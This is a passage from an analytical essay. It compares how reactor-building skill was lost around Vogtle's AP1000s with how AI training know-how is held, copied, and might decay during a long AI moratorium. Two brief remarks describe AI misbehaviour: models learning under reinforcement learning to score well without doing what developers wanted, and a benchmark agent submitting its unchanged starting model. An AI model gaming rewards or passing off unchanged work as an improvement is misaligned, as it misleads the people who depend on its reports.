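The units also shared a site, a switchyard, temporary workshops and most of the engineering. If accountants charged the shared items mainly to Unit 3, Unit 4 would look cheaper even if nobody had learned anything. No public account seems to divide these costs between the units.

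Even if measured perfectly, the saving on Unit 4 would differ from the cost of lost skill. Unit 4's crews used drawings that Unit 3's crews had already corrected, which would have saved money even for experienced builders. But the crews had little chance to apply what they had learned, because work on the two units began only eight months apart and many electricians left in between, so with more practice they might have saved more.

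The 20% saving on the second unit was unusually large. INL gives typical learning rates for reactors of 5% to 15% each time the number built doubles, and going from one unit to two is one doubling. Relearning should be faster than learning for the first time, so we would expect roughly this saving from an industry recovering old skills. We would also expect it if the first unit had gone exceptionally badly, and we can't tell which explanation is right from one pair of reactors.

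If each doubling of the number of reactors built cut the cost per reactor by another 20%, ignoring inflation, American builders would need to complete about 28 reactors before one cost as little as the original estimate of about $7 billion. This is not a forecast, but it suggests that the owners would have exceeded their estimate even with a skilled workforce.

Shirvan estimates that inexperience and an immature supply chain caused nearly a quarter of the overrun, and the saving on Unit 4 equals a little under a fifth of it. The two figures are not fully independent, because Shirvan used reported improvements between Units 3 and 4 to estimate the effect of experience. Both probably leave out some of the effect of lost skill, while the comparisons with Sanmen and with older American plants suggest a maximum of about half. Lost skill therefore most plausibly explains between a quarter and a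 third of the overrun, or roughly $6 billion to $8 billion. The new and unfinished design probably added more to the overrun than lost skill did.

### What the next AP1000 might cost

In 2022, MIT projected an overnight cost of $4,300 per kilowatt for the next American AP1000 and $2,900 for the tenth, in 2018 dollars. Its high estimate for the next reactor was $6,800. According to World Nuclear News' *AP1000 remains attractive option for US market, says MIT*, the $2,900 figure assumed that reactors would be built in a continuous series, with the tenth running by about 2045. Engineers and managers would take their experience from one reactor to the next, and crews would have little work to redo.

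Two years later, Shirvan projected that two more reactors at Vogtle would cost $8,300 to $10,375 per kilowatt in 2024 dollars. The upper figure adds 25% for unforeseen problems. Construction would take 80 to 96 months from the first concrete pour. At a site with no existing reactors, the cost would be at least $1,000 per kilowatt higher.

Most of the increase in MIT's main projection, from $4,300 to $8,300, comes from inflation and from including the owner's own costs, such as site preparation. Consumer prices rose by about 25% between 2018 and 2024, which turns $4,300 into about $5,400. Without the $1,500 of owner's costs, the $8,300 falls to $6,800. The like-for-like projection for the next reactors therefore rose by about a quarter, while the projection for later reactors in a mature series did not rise.

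Shirvan assumed that the next builders would start with a finished design, use the existing supply chain and avoid another bankruptcy. He also assumed they would benefit from much of the experience gained at Vogtle, though he reduced the saving from that experience because the contractors and many of the workers would change. The assumption about experience becomes weaker the longer the industry waits.

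Spangler and colleagues made a similar projection. In their moderate scenario, the next three pairs of AP1000s cost $10,000, $7,800 and $6,200 per kilowatt and take 7, 6 and 5.5 years to build. Once the design is mature, costs are 64% below Vogtle's. More than half of this fall comes from avoiding rework, and a quarter comes from higher labour productivity, which includes having enough trained workers and keeping them. They also modelled a Chinese-style improvement, in which costs fall by about 60% at the second attempt, but they consider this unlikely in the United States.

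The two projections are closely related. Shirvan was also an author of the Idaho study, as was Stewart, whose simulation of construction delays informed both projections. The Idaho team said it wanted to change the narrative about what new reactors cost, and it warned investors not to rely on its figures. Both projections assume that builders will use the lessons of Vogtle, and no American project has yet tested that assumption. Past practice is not reassuring, because American costs rose through the 1970s and 1980s while the industry was gaining experience.

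### A new gap after Vogtle

Unit 4 entered service in April 2024, and no other large reactor was under construction in the United States. A year later, Spangler and colleagues found no firm public orders for American AP1000s. They warned that the country could lose the suppliers and know-how it had just rebuilt, and then repeat the problems of building a reactor for the first time in decades.

The government then tried to create demand. In May 2025 President Trump set a goal of having ten large reactors under construction by 2030. That October, the government and Westinghouse's owners announced a plan for at least $80 billion worth of new reactors. Neither announcement was a firm order from a utility with a licensed site and a builder. There was also renewed interest in finishing the two abandoned reactors at V.C. Summer. Finishing them might restart work sooner, but, as at Watts Bar 2, it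 would give people less practice in organizing a site from scratch.

Even a prompt order would have left a gap of several years. A schedule published in 2006 allowed eighteen months between ordering an AP1000 and pouring the first nuclear concrete. A utility that ordered one in May 2025 and kept to that schedule would have poured concrete in about November 2026, and no AP1000 project has gone as fast as that schedule.

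The Energy Department says more than 30,000 workers trained at Vogtle, but there seems to be no public record of where they went afterwards. Electricians and pipefitters can maintain their general skills on other large projects, and some may have found work at operating reactors or on plans to reopen closed ones. They would still lose practice in the paperwork and inspections that make nuclear construction different. As in the 1980s, suppliers have to pay for nuclear quality programmes even when they have no orders.

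Foreign projects could preserve some of the knowledge. By April 2025 Westinghouse had contracts for three AP1000s in Poland, two in Bulgaria and nine in Ukraine. These projects could keep its designers and some of its managers busy, and give its suppliers a reason to stay in the business. They would do much less to preserve the skills of American craft workers. China had nine CAP1000s under construction and more than sixty planned, so it now has the most practical skill in building this type of reactor.

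For some people, the gap is already longer than Unit 4's completion date suggests. When Spangler and colleagues wrote, the people who tested the reactor had only recently finished, but more than a decade had passed since others organized the site and poured its first foundations. A manager who was 50 when crews poured Vogtle's first nuclear concrete in March 2013 was 63 by the end of 2026.

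## Where the know-how of frontier AI training is held

Reactor builders need welders, factories and site managers, and weapons designers need colleagues who can challenge their judgment. A much smaller group can train an AI model, and nearly all of the work is done on computers. Hugging Face, which hosts and trains open AI models, wrote in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) that two or three people with enough chips could probably now do the main training of a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. But those people would rely on software and data that many others had prepared.

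A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. During pretraining, a program feeds the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Developers then turn the model into a useful assistant during post-training. The software, settings and data for both stages are explicit knowledge, even if a company keeps the files secret. The tacit knowledge is what the staff know that isn't in the files.

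### Choosing data and predicting large runs

Hugging Face thinks developers influence a model most through their choice of data, and intuition is a poor guide to that choice. Scientific papers, for example, can make a small model worse, probably because their style is so narrow, even though they seem like ideal training material. Developers therefore run "ablations", small experiments that change one thing at a time. Hugging Face's staff tested data mixtures for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 11 trillion in the full run.

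One published study recommended that a quarter of the training data be computer code. When the staff tried this, the model got worse at English, so they settled on 10%. They had also tried published methods for choosing the proportions automatically, which did no better than careful manual tests. The final mixture is public, and another team could copy it in an afternoon. But a team with a different model or purpose would need its own experiments, and since it could not test every combination, it would still need judgment to decide which ones were worth running.

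Developers also use small runs to predict how well a large one will turn out. The usual formula, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became. Developers estimate E, A, B, α and β from many small training runs, then work out which combination of N and D gives the lowest error for the computing power they have.

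Hoffmann's results upset the plans for BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Its builders had allowed for at most 410 billion tokens, or about 2.3 per parameter, while the new results suggested about twenty. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that they responded by training their large models on an extra 25 billion tokens of repeated data, far too few to make up the difference. Later teams avoided the mistake by reading Hoffmann's paper. The finding was expensive to make but easy to pass on, as was the discovery about plutonium that upset Los Alamos's plans in 1944.

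The formula predicts only average error. It does not predict whether the finished model will write good programs, or whether training will hit faults that appear only in long runs on many chips.

### Keeping thousands of chips working

A frontier model is too large for one chip, so software divides the work among thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results. If one chip fails, the whole run usually stops, so developers regularly save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, to restart from.

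Meta's *OPT* (2022) describes how often this happened to a model with 175 billion parameters. Staff trained it on 992 chips over about two months. Hardware failures forced them to restart the run by hand at least 35 times, and they estimated that it restarted automatically more than 70 times. They took more than 100 machines out of service. The model's error also shot up several times when it should have been falling. The staff found they could steady the run by lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. The learning-rate curve in their paper records decisions they made during the run, so another team could not have used it as a plan. Meta also released the staff's logbook, which few other developers have done.

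By 2024, software was handling most of these failures. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours, but staff had to intervene significantly only three times. Engineers had written what they had learned from earlier failures into programs that detected faults and restarted the run.

Smaller teams were still doing some of this by hand. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) says that someone had to submit a new job each time an error stopped the run, although the team knew how to automate this. Hardware caused most of the interruptions, because the team had already fixed the software bugs in preliminary tests.

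Training with many chips is now probably the best-documented part of the work. In 2025 Hugging Face published a free manual on it of about 30,000 words, based on more than 4,000 experiments, as described in The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*. The largest experiment used 512 chips. Developers can also download the software that others used for large runs. One widely used package, Megatron-LM, has about 269,000 lines of code, and Hugging Face warns that beginners find it hard to modify.

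### Diagnosing a run that goes wrong

In its account of training SmolLM3, Hugging Face is unusually open about its mistakes. The team had already trained several models and tested its plans carefully, but within hours of starting the full run on 384 chips, the training speed fell sharply.

The staff first found that the 24-terabyte dataset was too big for their shared storage, which kept removing parts of it during training. They copied the data onto every machine, but training still slowed at intervals. They ruled out faulty hardware after seeing the same slowdowns on each machine they tested alone. The cause was the program that fed data to the model, which built an index that grew with the planned length of the run. Nobody had used this program for large-scale pretraining, and the short tests had not exposed the problem. The team replaced it with the one from its previous model.

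The model's error then became noisier. This reminded the staff of a bug they had found years earlier, in which a program had shuffled documents but not the passages within each batch. They checked the replacement program and found that it read long files in order, so one poor file could fill a whole batch. They reshuffled the data and restarted.

The most expensive fault showed only after two days and about a trillion tokens. SmolLM3 was doing worse on tests than its smaller predecessor had at the same stage, although its error was still falling normally. The team listed what they had not yet tested and suspected the code that split the model between two chips. Both chips were using the same random numbers to set their starting weights, when each should have had its own. The team corrected a few lines of code, discarded the training done so far, about a tenth of the planned total, and started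 again. The rest of the run was fairly uneventful.

Experience helped in two ways. The staff remembered the old shuffling bug, and a team loses that kind of knowledge when its members leave. They had also kept checkpoints from the previous model, without which they might not have known that the new one was underperforming. Like the surviving samples of original Fogbank, the checkpoints provided a reference for comparison, and a newcomer could use them too.

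The team fixed the last bug within a day of noticing the poor results. Reactor builders and weapons designers rarely learn so quickly whether a repair has worked. Fast feedback makes it easier to replace missing experience with experiments, at least for a team with chips to run them on. The four faults are now public, so other teams can check for them in advance.

However, Hugging Face says that every run produces new surprises, and that nobody fully understands why training becomes unstable, though it happens more often with larger models. It calls training a "learning-by-doing discipline" and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains a model every year. Hugging Face gives no measurements for this, but its prediction fits what economists found in factories.

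### Reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training

Post-training usually begins with examples of good answers for the model to imitate. Developers then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The algorithms are public, but choosing the tasks and how to score them is hard, because a model can learn to score well without doing what its developers wanted.

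Written recipes seem to transfer less well in post-training than in pretraining. Hugging Face's staff test pretraining ideas on smaller models, but they almost always run post-training experiments on the model they intend to release, because models behave too differently from one another. They also do what they call "vibe testing", which means talking to unfinished versions of the model. In one such session they discovered a problem they had not seen in their test scores. Their software had deleted every system message (the standing instructions for how a model should behave) from the training data.

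Companies with popular products may have another advantage. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by applying reinforcement learning directly to user feedback. A rival that knew exactly how to do this would still need users to provide the feedback.

### What open models leave out

Developers use "open" for two kinds of release. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights, which anyone can download and run, from open source, which adds the training data and code. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese companies, release weights. SmolLM, OLMo from the research institute Ai2, and the community project Marin are open source. A public consortium in Switzerland has also released the weights, data and code of a national model.

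Developers of the best-known open models disclose less. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none included the recipe for its data. If Hugging Face is right that data matters most, these developers are withholding the most valuable part of their explicit knowledge.

The most detailed public accounts also describe fairly small models. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, over 300 times as many as SmolLM3, though it uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Outsiders therefore have the least detailed guidance on the largest runs, where instability is most common.

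### How quickly other teams catch up

The Soviet and British bomb programmes tested how far good information could replace experience, and AI developers now run a similar test several times a year. Moonshot and DeepSeek cannot read the internal files of OpenAI or Anthropic, so if they quickly match those companies' models, the knowledge they lacked must be fairly easy to find in public or to work out.

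Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far major open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, he found the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score on an index of benchmarks, and counted the days between the two releases.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights released | Days behind at release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
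| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026. By then it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

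Other measures give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Barry found that the best open-weight model trailed by six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably a better guide to general ability.

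The choice of test can also change the result for a single model. The 71-day lag for Llama 3.1 405B is the time between its release and that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, so Raschka's index rates the two as roughly equal. The research firm SemiAnalysis, using different tests, found that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o's release. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have had better models in private for some time. A lag of four to ten months seems a safer estimate than three months.

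That is still very short, but it may not show how quickly a team could learn the skill from public documents alone, because followers can also train on the answers of a rival's model, a method called distillation. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Distillation can let a follower reproduce some of a model's abilities without discovering how the leader produced them, but the leader's model has to exist first.

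These teams also have contact with experienced people. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and worked at Google's AI laboratory. Researchers change employers, meet at conferences and talk to each other. Nobody knows how much this contact has helped the teams catch up, because the most useful conversations leave no public record.

Published methods help. Moonshot based Kimi K2 on the architecture of DeepSeek V3, and the first models in Alibaba's Qwen series used the architecture of Meta's Llama. Hugging Face explains that a team that builds on a proven design benefits from years of other people's debugging. This supports the view that much of the know-how is explicit, but it also means that the rapid followers in the table are not independent cases, since Moonshot, for example, relied on work that DeepSeek had already done.

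American export controls have limited Chinese companies' access to the best chips, so part of their lag probably reflects hardware, and the skill gap may be smaller than it looks. Amazon has no such limit and can easily recruit from the leading American laboratories, yet its Ergo model was 175 days behind and did not match Moonshot. Amazon may not have been trying to match the best closed models, though, and a single model is weak evidence.

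All of these teams were also training models continuously while they caught up. They had working software, staff who had recently used it, and their own earlier models for comparison. Their speed is good evidence that a practised team can catch up without a rival's private knowledge, but much weaker evidence that a team with no practice could.

### What the market for researchers shows

The extraordinary sums companies pay for individual researchers suggest that public documents don't contain everything important. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman was competing for the same people, and Meta disputed the impression that such offers were common. Still, Meta was clearly willing to pay a great deal, even though it already had chips, experienced staff and the records of several generations of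 Llama models.

We can't infer from these offers how much of the researchers' knowledge is tacit. If a company spends $10 billion a year on computing, a researcher who makes it 1% more efficient saves $100 million a year, even if the improvement is a formula that fits on a page. A new employee may also know which ideas failed at the old laboratory. That knowledge is valuable because it is secret, even though the old laboratory could have written all of it down. Hiring a researcher also weakens the competitor they leave.

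The laboratories' secrecy suggests that much of what they know is explicit. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, the hardware, the training method and how staff had built the dataset. The company cited competition and safety. Publishing these details would have carried little competitive risk if rivals could not use them without OpenAI's staff. The Canadian laser laboratory also withheld some details it could have published, and its visitors still learned things that nobody there had thought to mention. AI laboratories probably also know both things they choose to withhold and things they have not thought to mention.

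### How much of the skill AI models hold

AI models can now do some training research themselves, and the NanoGPT speedrun provides a good test of their progress. In this public competition, people try to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as quickly as possible on one machine with eight chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, they cut the time from 45 minutes to less than three. They also invented a training method called Muon, which later proved useful for much larger models.

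Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, gave AI agents the code for one record and asked them to reproduce the improvement that led to the next. They scored each attempt by the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovered:

share recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If the old record was ten minutes, the new one was eight and the agent took nine, it recovered half of the improvement. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. The best result was 46%, from OpenAI's o3-mini when it had a plain description of the change, a short paper about it and an outline of the code.

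More information did not always help. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it tried complicated changes and introduced bugs. One improvement used a new software tool, and agents did slightly worse when they were also given the tool's documentation. When an agent had to build on its own earlier code, it recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third. Like the laser builders who worked only from articles, these models could not reproduce a working result from a correct description of it.

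The models of 2026 are far better. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, 18 models worked alone on a related problem for up to nine days. They tried to reduce the number of training steps by improving the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. The starting point was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 2,726 after 811 experiments, which closed 82% of the gap. It had closed about 41% after one day, so about half of its progress came from working longer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 closed only 8%, though it worked for little more than a day.

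Zhao and colleagues warned that later models might have seen the human solutions in their training data, and the two tests are too different to compare directly. Even so, agents in 2025 could barely follow instructions, and about a year later agents achieved most of the progress that humans had made on a similar task.

They are weaker at jobs where success is less convenient to measure. In *AUTOEMBED*, El Assadi, Chung and Shah (2026) gave four agents one chip and ten hours to train embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a computer can search by meaning. All four agents greatly improved a basic model, and the best came within 1.5 points of a published model of the same size, but none meaningfully improved a model that was already strong. These agents seem to know standard methods well, but they could not get beyond what skilled people had already achieved.

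In December 2026 Meta and four American universities released Mini-Frontier-Lab, a benchmark that covers much more of a laboratory's work. Its 29 tasks range from pretraining a model to serving a finished assistant, and nine of them involve reinforcement learning. *Meta Hands AI Agents the Keys to an AI Lab* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best agent, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, met the standard of a human expert in 3.4% of its attempts. All the agents together had five clean passes in 464 attempts. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) also concludes that it cannot, based on early results from another benchmark.

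These results show that AI agents cannot yet replace a laboratory's staff, but they are weaker evidence of how much agents can help. An agent that does worse than an expert on a whole task may still write most of the code and find most of the bugs, while a person decides what to try next.

The skill the models do have is easy to copy. Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, closed 52% of the gap in Prime Intellect's test, almost as much as Anthropic's Opus 5. Nobody can read the skill in those weights as they would a manual, but anyone with enough chips can use it. The closest parallel is the PCR machine that replaced the technician with "golden hands", except that someone still has to check what a training agent has done. One agent in the embedding test submitted a model identical to the one it had started with, and two-thirds of its gain came from the prompts.

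## What a long AI moratorium would do to that know-how

A moratorium would interrupt the practice that keeps this know-how alive. But most people who worry about the end of a moratorium fear that AI would advance too quickly, because an overhang of unused capacity, such as chips or ideas, builds up during a halt. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (Jeffrey Heninger, AI Impacts, 2023) explains the concern with an imaginary five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities. Chip makers keep improving their products during the ban, so developers can train much larger models as soon as it ends. Capabilities then rise very fast, perhaps to the level they would have reached without a ban. Safety researchers have less time to study each generation of models, and society has less time to adjust.

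The argument assumes that developers could resume where they stopped. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, writes the speed of progress as an equation, which makes the assumption easy to see:

speed = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

F is the capability of a laboratory's best model, and φ(F) is how productive that model makes research. K is the laboratory's total computing power, and x is the share it spends on making models more capable. In Gan's illustrative scenario, ε is one half, so a laboratory has to quadruple its research computing to progress twice as fast. Computing power in the scenario doubles every six months, even during a pause. A laboratory that waits a year therefore has four times as much, and can repeat its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half.

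The equation has no term for people, so in the model a laboratory that dismissed its entire staff for a year would resume as fast as one that kept everybody. Gan lets safety knowledge lose value in some versions of the model, but the skill of training AI models never fades. That simplification is reasonable for a one-year pause but doubtful for a ten-year pause.

### Who has considered the people

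There seems to be no published estimate of how quickly frontier training skills would decay in a halt. Heninger, who comes closest to the question, looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for a case in which an outside event stopped a technology, its inputs kept improving, and progress then jumped back towards the old trend. The nearest match was the land speed record, which hardly moved from 1939 until 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke it. Two years of very fast progress followed, but the record did not quite return to its old trend. This is weak evidence about skill, because aircraft engineers had been building jet engines throughout.

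Heninger offers several explanations for the lack of examples, all of which he calls speculative. One is that people leave the field. If a ban looks likely to last more than a few years, fewer students choose the field and more of its workers change careers. Investors may return soon after a ban ends, but recruiting people again takes longer. He also points out that supporters of nuclear power hope, at best, to return to the construction costs of the 1960s, and don't expect the lower costs that the trend of those years would have produced by now. He thinks AI progress would probably resume at a similar or slower rate. He considers whether people would come back, but leaves open whether they could still do the work.

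In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement for a halt that could last for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than people until someone can show it is safe. They treat the scarcity of skilled people mainly as a help to inspectors, who would have fewer people to watch. Six developers' reports and announcements list 2,708 contributors in total. Allowing for companies that publish no such lists, Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. They also cite David Luan, who ran an Amazon AI laboratory and thought there were fewer than 150 people he would trust "with a giant dollar amount of compute".

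The conditions for lifting the moratorium may include a single, internationally monitored development project. That project would need staff, perhaps thirty years after the last large training run.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A* recommends a shorter interruption. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the plan has the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when models match top human experts, and restart in 2040. The rules for resuming training would require frontier companies to publish their algorithms, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. That would make public a lot of explicit knowledge that had been secret, which would help a new team much more than it would help the old ones.

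Some critics of moratoriums assume that developers would keep their skills. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports the philosopher's concern that a moratorium could leave many developers just below the permitted limit, ready to race when it ended, which they could do only if they still had the know-how.

### Three kinds of halt

How much skill would fade depends heavily on what the moratorium prohibits. The mildest version stops only the largest training runs. Scher and colleagues would set the limit at 10^24 arithmetic operations, hundreds of times less than the largest runs of 2025 used. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens, would then have taken about 2 × 10^23 operations, a fifth of the limit, so Hugging Face's team could still have trained it. DeepSeek V3 took about three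 times the limit.

If a moratorium banned only large training runs, the field as a whole would probably become more skilled, because researchers would go on inventing methods and teaching new colleagues using small models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds every year, which is why they don't think a limit on the size of runs is enough. Progress might slow if nobody could check new ideas at full scale. The field could also lose the skills that only large runs exercise, such as keeping thousands of chips working together and judging whether a result from a small model will hold for a big one.

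The second version also stops research. Under the draft agreement, governments would prohibit work that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, and would ban anyone from funding, publishing or teaching such work. The ban on teaching would cut off apprenticeship directly, which no government did to reactor builders or weapons designers. Teams could still train medium-sized models with inspectors' approval, but only by methods on an approved list. They would therefore get hardly any practice at inventing new methods, rather like the designers of today's conservative warheads.

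Other AI work would continue. Under the draft, people could still develop systems for particular uses such as medical diagnosis, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also predicts that the list of permitted activities would grow during a long moratorium. Millions of people could keep using existing models, and engineers could improve the instructions they give models, the software that lets models use tools, and the programs that check models' answers. This would preserve skill in using and testing models but do less to preserve the skill of training them, just as forty years of running reactors did little to preserve the skill of building them.

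In the third version, governments also switch off the existing models. Scher and colleagues want to keep these models in use, but their draft requires owners to turn off AI chips whenever inspectors cannot verify what the chips are doing. If the models were switched off, engineers who operate large clusters would lose their practice too, and nobody could ask a model for help with the restart, although copies of its weights might survive.

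No government has tried any of these halts, so the table's entries are judgments about which of the five kinds of loss would matter: forgotten skills, people leaving without successors, broken-up teams, closed suppliers and unusable records. Suppliers here are the companies that provide training data and specialist software.

| Length | No large runs | No research either | No use of models either |
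| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | Some teams that ran the largest jobs break up | Most training teams break up, and people start to get rusty | Teams that operate models break up as well |
| 10 years | Few people have recent practice with large runs, but smaller-scale skills are intact or better | People have forgotten details and settled in other jobs without training successors, some suppliers have closed, and old software needs repair | Most specialist suppliers have closed, and records are harder to use without models to search them |
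| 30 years | Almost nobody still working has managed a large run | All five losses are serious, though models can still explain the old methods | All five losses are serious, and newcomers have only records and a few retired experts |

### How many experienced people would remain

Suppose 15% of the remaining experienced staff leave each year and nobody replaces them. The share still there after n years is then 0.85ⁿ. The table shows this share for the 5,000 technical staff that Scher and colleagues estimate and for a group of 150, the upper end of Luan's figure.

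| Years into the halt | Share remaining | Of 5,000 technical staff | Of 150 people trusted with the largest runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 72% | 3,600 | 108 |
| 5 | 44% | 2,200 | 67 |
| 10 | 20% | 980 | 30 |
| 30 | Under 1% | 38 | 1 |

The 15% is an assumption. Los Alamos lost about a fifth of its workforce in the two years after 1993, or a little over 10% a year, and it still had weapons to maintain. A company that could no longer train frontier models might lose people much faster at first and more slowly later. At 10% a year, 35% would remain after ten years and 4% after thirty.

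People who leave a laboratory do not lose their skill immediately. If half of those who had left by the tenth year were willing to return, the restart would have about 60% of the original staff. Their knowledge would be out of date, but most could relearn and teach. A government that kept a list of names could therefore undo much of the loss after ten years, but little of it after thirty, when most would have retired. The draft agreement would produce something like that list as a side effect, because it lets inspectors interview former researchers and monitor where they work.

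Adding staff to Gan's equation gives a rough idea of whether the losses would cancel the overhang. Let s be the share of skill that remains, and suppose the speed of progress is proportional to it:

speed = s × φ(F) × (xK)^½

A laboratory then needs 1/s² times as much computing power to make up for lost skill. After five years at the 15% rate, s is 0.44 and the laboratory needs about five times as much. In Gan's scenario, computing power grows that much in 14 months, so a five-year halt would leave nearly four years of growth to spare. After ten years the laboratory needs 26 times as much, which takes 28 months of growth.

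By this calculation, the overhang far outweighs the loss of know-how as long as computing power keeps doubling every six months. The two effects cancel out when computing power grows by about 38% a year, and below that rate a laboratory would progress more slowly after restarting than it did before the halt. Growth could fall that low in a long halt. Heninger doubts that AI chips would keep improving as usual without one of their major markets, and the draft agreement would prohibit research on better chips.

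In the equation, computing power can also replace any missing skill. That assumption is reasonable for jobs such as testing data mixtures, where a team with more chips can run more experiments, but extra chips help less when a team does not know which of its results to distrust.

### What files, small runs and working models could preserve

The calculation so far assumes that all skill leaves with the staff, which is too pessimistic. Suppose records, small-scale practice and working models together preserve a fixed share of a laboratory's experience, and the rest declines by 15% a year as staff leave. If cost falls 20% with each doubling of experience, as in the aircraft-style producer example, a laboratory's first model after the halt would cost the following multiples of its cost with no loss of skill.

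| Share preserved | After 2 years | After 10 years | After 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.10 times | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
| 50% | 1.05 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 80% | 1.02 times | 1.06 times | 1.07 times |

A ban on large training runs alone might preserve 80% of the know-how, and a ban that also covered research might preserve about 50%. If the models were shut down too, between 10% and 50% could survive, depending on the records. These are guesses, and nobody has measured a learning curve for training runs. But even the worst figure in the table is modest by the field's standards. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory whose costs doubled would lose six months of growth in computing power.

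Nuclear engineers left behind drawings and memos, but an AI laboratory can copy its entire working environment, including the data, the code, the exact version of every program, the logs and the checkpoints. The copy would preserve even details that nobody thought important, such as any equivalent of the impurity in Fogbank. A new team could also use the checkpoints to compare its model with the old one at every stage, as Hugging Face did.

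A company might not keep all this, however, because it would have little reason to pay for storing and maintaining files from a main business that the government had just outlawed. If the company went bankrupt, its records could end up with an owner who didn't understand them. Governments might not want the records kept, either. The draft agreement prohibits sharing banned research, and a complete archive of frontier training would attract thieves, just as a complete weapons archive would have if the laboratories had built one.

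Small training runs would preserve a different part of the skill. A team that trained one model the size of SmolLM3 every year would still choose data, look for bugs and teach newcomers. These are most of the daily tasks of training, and people would stay good at them because feedback comes within days. The draft agreement allows runs of this size, so a government could keep a few teams in practice.

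Working models may matter most to a team restarting AI development. In 2026 engineers used AI agents to port or rebuild large existing programs, including Bun, which runs software written in JavaScript, and the program behind GitHub's Copilot agent. After ten years, old training code would also need to be ported or rebuilt, because it depends on particular chips and on other software that would have changed. An agent that can read all the code and test each change is very useful once nobody remembers why the code was written that way. Engineers can check a new version against the old one while the old one still runs, but a restart team might have no machine that still ran the original and would then have to rely on saved logs and checkpoints.

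How much AI models could contribute to a restart would depend on when the pause began. In 2026 the best agents rarely met an expert's standard on a laboratory's tasks, so they could only assist. Under Plan A the pause would begin with models that match top human experts. If those models stayed in use, they would still have the skills to train their successors in 2040, regardless of what had happened to the staff.

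### Why AI skill might recover faster than nuclear skill

AI developers would not have to find welders and forges or relearn how to run a large building site. They could also experiment quickly. Y-12's staff needed about two years of trials to make good Fogbank again, partly because each trial required running a factory. A team with enough chips can train a small model, see what is wrong with it and train another in the same week.

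The new teams in 2036 would also know what was possible, for example that a program that predicts the next word can learn to write software, and they could use published results to avoid many dead ends. Their public literature would be far more complete than what the three Livermore physicists had when they designed a bomb. That experiment did not include building the bomb, but building a model mostly means running the code.

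These are good reasons to expect that after a ten-year halt, a competent team would need months, or at most a year or two, to match the models that existed when the halt began. This estimate is a guess based on the Fogbank trials and on how quickly AI companies now catch up with one another. Going beyond the old models is harder, and the estimate doesn't cover it.

### What a restarted team might get wrong

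The largest gap would be in judgment about scale. People who manage big training runs learn which warning signs to take seriously, and little of that is written down. The overhang would make their absence more harmful. Five years of growth at Gan's rate would multiply computing power by about a thousand, so a restarted laboratory could attempt a run a thousand times larger than any its staff had seen. A cautious laboratory would work up to that size in stages, but one in a race might skip some of them.

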